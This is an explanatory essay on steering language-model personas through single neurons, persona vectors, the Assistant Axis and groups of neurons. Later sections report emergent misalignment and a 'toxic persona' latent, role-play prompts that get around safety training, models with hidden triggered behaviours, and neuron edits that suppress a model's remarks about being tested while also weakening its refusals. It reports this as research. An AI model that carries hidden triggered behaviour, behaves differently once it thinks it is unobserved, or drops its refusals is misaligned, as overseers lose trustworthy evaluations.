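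To find out whether ordinary text ever pushes the neuron that far, an experimenter could run the model over a large amount of text and record the neuron's highest activation. Suppose the stream has length 100, the smallpox neuron's output vector has length 2, and its highest activation is 10. The neuron then adds at most 20, or 0.2 stream lengths. The library's strongest push, 1.25 stream lengths, would be more than six times as large. If the virus persona also appeared at 0.2, the neuron might produce it in ordinary use, but if it appeared only at 1.25, it would be the model's response to a state that none of the text produced.

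A neuron's natural activation also varies from token to token. Tigges and colleagues found that mainly the strongest activations matter, so a typical neuron has little influence on most tokens. A steering experiment usually adds the same vector at every token of the prompt and the reply. Even if this only raised the neuron to its natural maximum, the neuron would stay active for far longer than usual.

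In some models, no activation, however strong, could match these pushes. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rescale each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which Liu found limits one neuron's effect to a cosine of 0.19. Adding the output vector directly to the stream bypasses this limit and overstates what the neuron can do. Qwen and Llama models have no such limit, so raising the activation and adding the vector have the same effect.

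A weak push may have a different effect from a strong one, rather than a milder version of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. At one length it produces text with a negative sentiment, and at the others something unrelated. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, and a neuron's output vector may well be more consistent. But the library shows only the strongest coherent reply for each push, and a neuron that produces a smallpox virus persona at 1.25 could produce plain Qwen or a different character at 0.5.

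### What else could produce the personas

Rivera compared the pushed replies with the model's normal answer. This shows that the pushes changed the answers, but not that neurons are special. Testing whether neurons are special would require pushing the model equally hard in random directions, a control the library doesn't include.

A control using 10,000 random pushes would take only about 1% as many runs as the original experiment. If neurons are no better than random directions at producing personas, it should produce about 390, give or take 40. A much lower number would suggest that the neurons' output vectors tend to point towards personas the model can adopt. A similar number would mean that many directions in the model lead to odd characters, and that the neurons are just a convenient list of some of them. In either case, pushing a particular neuron would still cause the particular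 persona.

A model might lose its usual identity and take on another even if no neuron encodes the new one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that measures how far a model is in its default Assistant mode. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to identify as other entities. Pushing one neuron could happen to have the same effect, with the model forming a replacement identity from whatever else was in its residual stream.

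Chance overlap alone wouldn't explain the accident, though. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically overlaps with the Assistant direction by about 1/64, so even a push of 1.25 stream lengths would move the stream only 2% of its length along that direction. Either these neurons' output vectors align with the Assistant direction much better than chance, or later layers turn a general disturbance into a loss of the Assistant. Measuring the stream's position along this direction before and after each push would test both ideas.

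The prompt may also explain much of the effect. "Who are you?" calls for an answer that begins with "I am", and when the push adds a strong smallpox signal to the stream, "a smallpox virus" is a likely way to finish. In that case the neuron supplies only a topic, and the model answers as a character because of the question. Asking for a soup recipe would help distinguish a persona from a topic. A model with a virus persona should give the recipe as a virus would, while a model with only the topic might add a warning about smallpox to an ordinary recipe. Rivera used one prompt and lists this as a limitation.

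Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, tried four published single-neuron recipes on a chatbot character in Qwen3.5-4B and found what looks like this confusion between topic and character. Steering a neuron labelled "Partner" inserted words such as "partner", and steering one labelled "Sleepy" brought in sleep. "Second Guesser" made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive, incoherent text. These failures show that a recipe can work in one demonstration and still be useless for building a character. They don't prove the labels wrong, because Chawla and Dhiman wanted a guarded but warm character, which none of the labels quite describes.

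### Talkie and a map of territorial claims

It is much harder to tell whether a push produced a persona if the model already answers as a person. In *Talkie Persona Library*, Benjamin Breen adapted Rivera's method to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, one of the discoverers of the sentiment neuron, trained Talkie on English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Without any push, Talkie may well introduce itself as a historical person or a member of some profession, so Breen warns that the number of personas alone doesn't measure the effect of a push.

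Talkie has 547,840 neurons, and Breen began with a random sample of 400, ten from each layer. Each batch of replies included controls, generated with no neuron pushed. Breen gave the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, only the text of each reply, without saying which neuron was pushed, how hard, or whether the reply was a control. This guards against bias better than the Qwen library's method, in which the judge compared each reply with the normal answer and could be biased towards finding a difference.

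The personas in Talkie include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. They are odd enough to stand out from Talkie's ordinary answers, but they were selected for being odd. After the random sample, Breen searched the more promising layers, tried another 5,984 combinations of neuron and direction, and pushed 813 pairs of neurons together. An AI agent then picked 42 results for being surprising, specific and readable, so this selection doesn't show how often a push works. Breen also tried some of the neurons with two other prompts, which is a start on the persistence test. Breen describes a surprising first-person sentence as "a lead for follow-up, not confirmation of a stable identity".

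Edward Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* covers a narrower tendency, how Qwen3.5-4B answers questions about who owns various regions. It shows the answers on a world map, with symbols for places that the model labels independent or disputed. Readers can select one of 14 neurons and see how pushing it up or down changes the map. Views on borders could be part of a persona, though they are not a persona by themselves.

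Unlike a single question, the map gives some idea of how specific a neuron's effect is. If pushing a neuron makes the model call half the world disputed, the neuron probably concerns disputes in general rather than any one territory. But Benson chose the accompanying prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so they can't show how often the neuron would matter in other conversations. The map also compares each push only with the model's unpushed answers. An equally strong push in a random direction might move some borders too, particularly where the model was already close to giving a different answer.

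### A neuron for keeping one's distance

After the published recipes failed, Chawla and Dhiman searched for a neuron themselves. Their experiment has the best controls of those described here. They wanted to create a "distant crush", a fictional texting partner who is guarded and only sometimes warm, so they wrote a guarded reply and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the guarded character answers "Can we meet again soon?" by saying it may have time next week, while the eager one suggests tomorrow.

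They then ran both sets of replies through Qwen3.5-4B and measured the difference in each neuron's average activation. To make the neurons comparable, they multiplied each difference by the length of the neuron's output vector and divided by the typical length of the stream. Neuron 7515 in layer 9 looked promising, so they tested it on new messages by adding its output vector at 0.3 stream lengths, less than a quarter of the library's strongest push. The system prompt only described the character as Sam, a 27-year-old human texting a friend, and limited reply length.

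Three language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without knowing which neuron had been pushed. These are the averages for nine messages with three replies each:

| Push | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in the same layer, 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
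| Neuron 7515, 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Pushing the random neurons also made Sam more distant. Depending on the rater, the most effective of the three produced between 38% and 48% of the change that neuron 7515 produced at the same strength. Someone who compared neuron 7515 only with the unpushed model would have attributed the whole change to that neuron. Any moderately strong push may make an eager character a little less eager, which is a good reason to want the control that the Qwen library lacks.

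Neuron 7515 still did clearly better than the random ones, and it worked in both directions. In short conversations, Chawla and Dhiman pushed it up for some replies and down for others. The raters judged that Sam's replies moved the right way in 21, 19 and 18 of the 24 planned mood changes, compared with 7, 9 and 8 for a random neuron on the same schedule. Pushing neuron 7515 down didn't make Sam noticeably warmer than usual, probably because Sam was already about as eager as the scale allowed.

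When the replies differed, a human reviewer who didn't know their source also found those from neuron 7515 more distant than those from a random neuron. But many pairs seemed about the same to the reviewer, so the effect can't be large.

The results on specificity were mixed. When Chawla and Dhiman asked Sam what 9 times 6 is, the model answered correctly in all three trials with no neuron pushed, and in eight out of nine with random neurons pushed. With neuron 7515 pushed at 0.3, Sam answered correctly only once, and some of the other replies were "Who cares about math", which is in character. This suggests that the neuron made Sam less cooperative in general, rather than changing only how Sam treats a friend.

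The effect didn't always persist. Even under the push, Sam greeted one message about a new job with "OMG that's insane". Without the Sam prompt, the same push lowered rated warmth on six ordinary assistant tasks only from 3.28 to 3.06 out of 5. So the neuron seems to adjust a character that the prompt has already set up. Chawla and Dhiman didn't compare the push with adding "you are guarded" to the prompt, which might have worked better.

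### What happens when neurons are switched off

None of these experiments tests whether a neuron is necessary for a persona. A test on the smallpox neuron would switch it off, ask Qwen3-8B to pretend to be a smallpox virus, and check whether the imitation gets worse. It probably wouldn't get much worse. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got one fact wrong, so a whole character is unlikely to depend on one neuron.

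The best-known ablation studies of selective units come from image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off units and measured how much the networks' accuracy fell. How selectively a unit responded to one class of image was a poor predictor of that drop. They suggested that a network may not need its selective units to perform well, which would give little reason to search for a Holmes neuron.

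Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it would reduce overall accuracy. But they also found that removing a single unit could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity predicted this damage well.

Both results can be true because severe damage to one ability may barely change an average over many. Suppose a classifier recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on lighthouses from 80% to 30% without affecting anything else. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Similarly, an experimenter who switches off a Holmes neuron and measures the model's loss on general text would find almost no change, even if the model could no longer play Holmes at all. The experimenter has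 to test how well the model plays Holmes, with Poirot and a few ordinary tasks for comparison.

### A switch and a store

A neuron could pass all five tests without containing much of the persona it controls. For example, a model might have one Holmes neuron in layer 10 and 300 neurons in later layers that respond to its output. One of these might make the model mention the violin when the conversation turns to music, another might make it mention Baker Street when someone asks for an address, and others might adjust its vocabulary. Pushing the Holmes neuron would produce a convincing Holmes. Switching it off would remove the signal the 300 neurons respond to, so the model couldn't play Holmes when a user asked.

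If someone changed the weights of the 300 neurons so that they added facts about Dracula instead, pushing the Holmes neuron would produce Dracula, even though the Holmes neuron itself hadn't changed. So the Holmes neuron is a switch, and the 300 neurons store the character. If those neurons also help with other characters, they store it in a distributed code.

Switching on a persona takes little information. Choosing one of 50,000 characters takes about 16 bits, while a single page about Holmes contains thousands. A neuron's output vector can hold more than 16 bits, and it could well include some of Holmes's general manner. But the vector never changes, so other parts of the model must select when to mention his violin and when to mention his address.

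Liu's Chinese neuron acts as a switch. Pushing it makes Qwen3-4B write in Chinese, but one vector can't plausibly contain the language's vocabulary and grammar. The model could already write Chinese, and the push only selected that ability. Qwen3-8B must likewise have already contained information about smallpox.

The distant crush depends on even more factors outside the neuron. Chawla and Dhiman wanted the character to alternate between guarded and warm, and neuron 7515 can move it either way. But they scheduled each change in advance, so the inconsistency that defines the character came from their schedule. The character also relied on the prompt for Sam and on the rest of the model to generate the sentences.

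To test whether the neuron is a switch that triggers the persona or a store of its content, an experimenter can turn the neuron off and try to elicit Holmes another way, such as by giving the model several pages of his dialogue to continue. If the full persona still appears, the neuron held none of the content that the model needs. The experimenter can also leave the neuron on and remove 30 of the 300 neurons suspected of storing the content. The model should then still call itself Sherlock Holmes but get about a tenth of the details wrong.

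## Traits carried by directions and by groups of neurons

Most researchers who want to change a model's character calculate a direction in the residual stream from examples of the character, or change thousands of neurons at once, rather than look for a single neuron. They have tested both methods on hundreds of questions, and the successes and failures give some idea of how a model represents a trait.

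### How to make a persona vector

A persona vector is a model's average activation when it shows a trait minus its average activation when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known method for computing one in 2025 and applied it to evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The method starts from a written description of the trait. For example, *Steering at the Source* (2026), which uses vectors for the same three traits, describes evil as actively seeking to make humans suffer out of malice.

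*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining steps. A language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. Each pair has one instruction to show the trait and one to avoid it. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers average its residual stream over the tokens of each reply. They keep the other 20 questions for testing the vector.

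For one layer, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, write the result as

$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i - N_i\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the average activation over a reply with the trait and $N_i$ is the average over a reply to the same question without it. The set $S$ contains only the pairs in which a second model judged that the first reply showed the trait and the other didn't.

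Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the evil replies average (3, 1, 5) while the other replies average (1, 1, 6). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona vector, (2, 0, −1). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of replies share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps anything that regularly accompanies the trait. If the evil replies are also more theatrical, adding the vector will probably make the model more theatrical too.

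The dot product of $v$ with the stream measures how strongly the trait is present. Adding $\alpha v$ to the stream steers the model towards the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative. According to Sun and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it.

### Adding and subtracting traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues made ten vectors, one for each end of the scales in the Big Five, a standard description of human personality. Its scales are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A language model scored the steered replies from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. These are the results for four of the ten vectors:

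| Trait | Subtracted once | No steering | Added once | Added twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing vector works very well. Adding the dependable vector could hardly raise a dependability score that started at 93.5, but subtracting it made the model less dependable. The self-interested vector had little effect even at double strength, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues attribute to safety training. The vector may also be weak because a model that rarely gives selfish replies provides poor examples for making it.

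They then combined vectors and tested the model on scenarios based on a 44-item personality questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

The vectors are only roughly perpendicular, so adding one can also shift the model along others. The nervous vector, for example, overlaps with the careless one, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as distracted. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding the first at strength 2 raises the projection onto the second by 0.6. Feng, Zhao and colleagues found these side effects predictable enough that vector arithmetic still worked.

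However, adding two trait vectors does not necessarily combine their traits. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt deliberately searched for such a pair, so vectors made from averages may well combine more reliably, but each pair still needs to be tested.

The PERSONA system can also change a character's mood during a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts from the conversation how far to move along each scale, and the system adds up the corresponding vectors. In one example, a food truck owner sounds harried as the queue gets longer. Chawla and Dhiman, by contrast, had to schedule the moods of their distant crush character by hand.

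### Ratings and choices

In these experiments, a language model reads the replies and judges whether the steering worked. Sun and Zhang also tested how the steered model behaved. They made vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5-7B and had the model play economic games. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. Its explanations also used the word "kind" more often, 1.1 times per reply compared with 0.02 without steering.

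The altruism vector affected decisions as well as tone, but not always to the same degree. In the apology game, the model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation. Steering at strength 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

The forgiveness vector did worse. In trust games with a player who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering raised the forgiveness ratings, but the model's choices became less forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence, then sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the steering had worked. Nearly all the other results in this area also rest on a language model's ratings, which is a reason to be careful with them.

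Subtracting the altruism vector made the model slightly more selfish down to strength −2, but beyond that its offers rose again in two of the games. If altruism and selfishness were opposite ends of one line, subtracting more should have made the model keep more. Sun and Zhang suggest that the two may lie along different directions. Strong steering also makes replies less coherent, so the rising offers could partly result from the model no longer working properly.

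A second vector, for expecting altruism from others, shifted the model's predictions about another player more than the original altruism vector did. This suggests that the model represents being generous and expecting generosity at least partly separately.

### A map of roles

Lu and colleagues applied the same method to whole characters. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including consultant, bard, ghost and swarm. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the replies that fitted the role to get its vector. They kept separate vectors for replies in which the model fully took on the character and replies in which it still called itself an AI.

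They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. If the roles had nothing in common, describing them would take hundreds of directions. The small number is what one would expect if characters are bundles of shared attributes.

Nineteen numbers may not be enough to specify Sherlock Holmes. The roles are broad types, not named individuals, and whatever distinguishes Holmes from other detectives could easily be in the remaining 30%.

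The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the range from the consultants' end, but on each of the next nine directions it was at least 27% from either end.

The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation as the default Assistant minus its average activation when fully playing roles. To test it, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as debugger and lawyer, that a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen3-32B answered the debugger prompt as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. As an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Under the same steering, Llama adopted human and nonhuman personas about equally often, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman ones.

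The axis thus controls whether the model stays the Assistant, but the prompt and the rest of the model largely determine which persona replaces it. Personas at similar positions on the axis can also differ in how dangerous they are. Angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives harmful answers more often.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Let $v$ be the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ a threshold. At each token, their method changes the stream to

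$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the threshold is 10 and the reading along the axis is 4, the method adds $6v$, which brings the reading up to 10. If the reading is 12, nothing changes. Applied in 8 layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to get around safety training, without lowering the models' overall scores on four ability tests. Unlike ordinary steering, which pushes every token by the same amount, this method changes the stream only when the reading is below the threshold.

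### A toxic persona and a bridge

Steering can also use a latent from a sparse autoencoder. The best-known persona latent comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in general. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes this as a shift into a broadly coherent "evil" persona. On this view, the model learns to write insecure code partly by becoming the kind of character who would write it.

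OpenAI researchers searched for the cause in two steps. They first compared the activity of latents before and after the harmful training and picked those that changed most. They then steered the model with each of these and had another model grade the replies. Steering with one latent, which they named "toxic persona", could bring out the misbehaviour. Because steering takes so much computing, they tested only the latents from the first step. They would have missed any important latent whose activity had barely changed.

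A project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested whether a model needs such directions to become misaligned. The researchers removed the directions for unwanted concepts during the narrow training. This cut misaligned replies to a tenth, and the model learned the narrow task just as well. The general misbehaviour therefore depended heavily on those concepts, though probably not on them alone.

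The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found is less closely related to personas. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the latent responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. Strong steering with it still made Claude say that it was the bridge, so a latent for a topic can change what a model claims to be, much as the smallpox neuron did. The toxic persona latent fits its name better because it was chosen for its effect on behaviour across many questions.

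Sparse autoencoder latents aren't necessarily the best tool for steering models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple methods worked better.

### Why one direction is not one neuron

Neither a persona vector nor a latent is a neuron. Each is a single direction, but it can involve any number of neurons. A standard way to measure how widely a vector spreads over its coordinates is the participation ratio:

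$$\text{PR}(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

If only one coordinate is nonzero, the ratio is 1. If all $n$ coordinates are equal in size, it is $n$. The vector (3, 1, 1, 1) has a ratio of $12^2/84$, or about 1.7. Making a vector longer doesn't change its ratio. A random direction typically has a ratio of about $n/3$, because some of its coordinates are larger than others by chance. For the 12,288 neurons in a layer of Qwen3-8B, that is about 4,096.

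The ratio counts neurons only if each coordinate is a neuron's activation. Persona vectors are in the residual stream, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees can turn (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which raises the ratio from 1 to 2 but doesn't have to change what the model does.

The *Neuron Persona Library* adds a single neuron's output vector, and even that vector could easily have a ratio over a thousand in a stream of 4,096 coordinates. A high ratio in the stream is therefore not evidence that a trait involves many neurons.

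To count the neurons behind a persona vector, one has to divide the vector into their contributions. Let $w_j$ be neuron $j$'s output vector and $\Delta a_j$ how much higher its average activation is with the trait than without it. The neuron's contribution along the persona vector is then

$$c_j = \Delta a_j\,(w_j \cdot \hat v)$$

where $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. In a model such as Qwen3-8B, adding these contributions over all the layers so far, together with those of the attention parts and the starting vectors, gives exactly the length of $v$. The participation ratio of the $c_j$ is then a measure of how many neurons write the trait.

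If 300 neurons contribute equally, the ratio is 300. But the formula weights large contributions heavily. If one neuron contributes 10 and ninety others contribute 1 each, the ratio is only 3.6, although the first neuron supplies a tenth of the total. A low ratio would therefore be a reason to look for an important neuron, but it wouldn't show that the neuron is enough on its own.

### Changing 20,000 neurons

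Researchers can also look for a trait in individual neurons. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, wrote roughly 36,000 test items for each Big Five trait and had Llama-3-8B answer them in character, for instance as an extravert or an introvert. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens on which its gate value was positive. If that share differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two characters, they assigned the neuron to the trait.

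About 20,000 neurons, or 4.4% of the model's total, met this standard for a trait. Most are probably not dedicated to that trait. A neuron that is active on 56% of an extravert's tokens and 45% of an introvert's would qualify, but its activity is very weak evidence of which of the two is speaking.

To make the model extraverted, Deng and colleagues switched off the introvert neurons and raised the gate value of each extravert neuron by

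$$1.4\; a_{95}\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the two shares, and $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activity across tokens. A neuron with a difference of 10 points gets an increase of about half its $a_{95}$, and one with a difference of 35 points gets about 1.2 times its $a_{95}$. These increases are about as large as ordinary activity, which is probably not true of the pushes in the *Neuron Persona Library*.

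Raising the gate value makes a neuron add more of its output vector when its input number is positive, and subtract more when that number is negative. So the method amplifies whatever the neuron would do in that context, whereas a push always adds the same vector.

A language model rated both ends of each scale out of 5, so the best possible score for a trait is 10. The table gives averages over the five traits. All the figures come from Deng and colleagues except the one for PERSONA's vectors, which Feng, Zhao and colleagues measured on the same benchmark.

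| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| An earlier kind of steering vector | 8.20 |
| A prompt with one adjective | 8.39 |
| A detailed prompt | 9.43 |
| Changing about 20,000 neurons | 9.43 |
| PERSONA's vectors | 9.60 |
| Further training for each trait | 9.61 |

The two kinds of steering vector differ by 1.4 points, while neurons and PERSONA's vectors differ by less than 0.2. How one chooses a direction therefore seems to matter more than whether one uses a direction or a group of neurons. A well-written description of the personality in the prompt does as well as changing 20,000 neurons, and five human judges also ranked the replies from these two methods nearly equally.

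Success varied by trait and model. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons scored 9.92 for neuroticism and 8.50 for openness. In a Mistral model, they scored 7.43 for agreeableness, a point below the one-adjective prompt.

The count of 20,000 neurons depends on the 10-point threshold, so it isn't the number that a trait requires. But when Deng and colleagues lowered the threshold for agreeableness, the trait score rose gradually as they included more neurons. If a handful of neurons had controlled the trait, adding more should have made little difference.

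The larger sets also made the text less fluent. Most scores on general ability tests fell slightly, and the biggest drop came from making the model neurotic, apparently because it became less confident of its answers. Like Sam's refusal to multiply 9 by 6, this drop is partly in character, so it is hard to separate the trait from its side effects.

### Readouts and written answers

Changing what a model represents about a trait doesn't always change what it writes. *Psychological Concept Neurons* gave Llama-3-8B 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it to name the Big Five trait each one concerned. The study ranked neurons for each trait by how well their activations picked out statements about that trait, then set the top neurons for a wrong trait to very high values and those for the right trait to very low ones.

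Changing 30% of the neurons in layer 16, about 4,300, made a linear probe misclassify the trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, but had almost no effect on the label the model wrote. Even changing 30% of all the neurons in the model, about 138,000, produced the intended label at most about half the time. In many of the failures, the model wrote "Extraversion" instead.

The probe reads the stream near where the researchers changed it, but the written label also depends on later layers, which can still get the right answer from other neurons and from earlier tokens. An experimenter who checked only the probe would greatly overestimate how well the neurons control the model.

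Deng and colleagues had much more effect on the text with far fewer neurons, probably because their task was easier to influence. They changed the neurons throughout a long reply to an open question, whereas the labelling experiment changed them for only one token, and the statement in the prompt still pointed to the right answer. Naming a trait is also different from having it, since a shy person can recognise a description of an extravert.

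The 60 statements include only 12 per trait, so with roughly 459,000 neurons to choose from, some will match a trait by chance. The researchers chose and tested the neurons on the same statements, so the success rates may be too high.

### The same trait in different situations

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether the neurons for a trait vary by topic. They sorted Deng and colleagues' questions into 30 topics and identified the neurons for each trait separately in each topic. They then plotted the results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on a map that places similar sets of neurons close together. The largest distance between two topics within one trait was comparable to the distance between different traits.

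The method may exaggerate these differences. The map records how often each neuron is active, but records zero if the neuron's difference between the two characters misses the 10-point threshold. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens, and its difference is 10.1 points in one topic and 9.9 in another. The map records 0.6 for the first topic and 0 for the second, although the neuron behaves almost identically in both. But similar topics ended up near each other, and random threshold effects wouldn't produce that.

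Wei and colleagues used the finding to steer the model. For each new question, their method estimates how similar the situation is to each of the 30 topics and gives more weight to the neurons for the most similar ones. The average score rose from 9.43 to 9.59. Openness accounts for all of this gain, rising from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. The situation therefore seems to matter much more for some traits than for others. Openness covers imagination, politics and a taste for new places, so a single set of neurons may not be enough to represent it.

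### Neurons behind trained behaviour

Deng and colleagues needed thousands of model replies to find their neurons. Shone and Dunlap needed no examples of the behaviour, and the neurons they chose steered about as well as trained methods. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked these neurons using existing descriptions of them, the passages that activate them most strongly, and the words their output vectors promote.

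Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a specially trained model with the same neuron before that training. The models included cases of emergent misalignment, models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They concluded that the training reused functions that the neurons already had. If that is generally true, training on insecure code makes more use of neurons that already contributed to evil characters, rather than building such a character from nothing.

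The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, models trained on one narrow task may be unusually easy to audit, because this training leaves clearer traces than a more varied mix of data would.

### Side effects on refusal

Neurons that contribute to one tendency often contribute to others. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B and several versions of OLMo 3, they looked for neurons whose activations differed in sentences such as "This appears to be a test". They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning.

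The models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of their replies before the change, depending on the model and the test, and in at most 1.4% afterwards. Changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Many steering experiments lack this control.

But QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals fell even in replies that had never mentioned a test, and the missing remarks about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. The drop therefore seems to have little to do with a model behaving better when it detects that it is being watched.

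Much of the rest came from the neurons' output vectors, which contained a component along the direction for refusal. Let $\Delta$ be the change that the intervention makes to an MLP's output and $\hat r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues removed the part of the change that affects refusal:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\Delta \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

If $\Delta$ is (−3, −2) and refusal is the second coordinate, $\Delta'$ is (−3, 0). With this correction, the models still rarely mentioned being tested, and about half of the lost refusals came back. The tendencies to mention being tested and to refuse can therefore be partly separated as directions, even though they share neurons.

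*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a similar conflict between safety and helpfulness. Many of the most important neurons for one are also important for the other, but the two need different activation patterns. Setting the shared neurons to the pattern for helpfulness made the models less safe, and vice versa. This is a distributed code of the kind Hinton and colleagues described.

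*Psychological Concept Neurons* found much less sharing of neurons between traits. The top neurons for different Big Five traits overlapped less than random sets would. But the selection method makes low overlap likely, because it favors neurons that respond to one trait and not to the other four. A neuron that contributes equally to agreeableness and conscientiousness would rank low for both.

### One direction, several or a region

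Subtracting two averages always gives exactly one vector, so the existence of a persona vector doesn't show that a trait is one direction. Suppose a model has two unrelated features with perpendicular directions, one for praising bad poems and one for giving in during arguments. Half of the questions bring out only the first feature and the other half only the second, each at strength 4. The sycophancy vector is then 2 units of each. Adding it twice would add 4 units of each, making the model both praise bad poems and give in, so steering would appear to work.

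To tell the difference, an experimenter could make one vector from the poetry questions and another from the questions about arguments. If sycophancy is one direction, the two vectors should be nearly parallel, and each should also affect sycophancy on the other's questions. In the example, they would be perpendicular, and the poetry vector would have no effect on sycophancy about arguments.

A single direction is a good approximation for traits such as outgoingness at moderate strengths, where the scores rise steadily and the vector combines with others roughly as expected. Altruism seems to involve several directions, since subtracting its vector doesn't reliably produce selfishness, and expecting generosity from others requires a separate vector. Wei and colleagues' results suggest the same for openness, though they come from groups of neurons rather than from directions.

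A whole persona is better described as a region of activation space than as a single direction. The default Assistant is near the end of one direction and in the middle range of many others, and it is still recognisable as the same character after small movements within that region. Steering away from the Assistant gives varied results because there are many ways to be far from it. One model becomes a software developer called Alex Carter, and another speaks like a mystic. Producing a particular character, such as Holmes, requires steering along several directions at once or adding a prompt that supplies whatever the steering leaves out.
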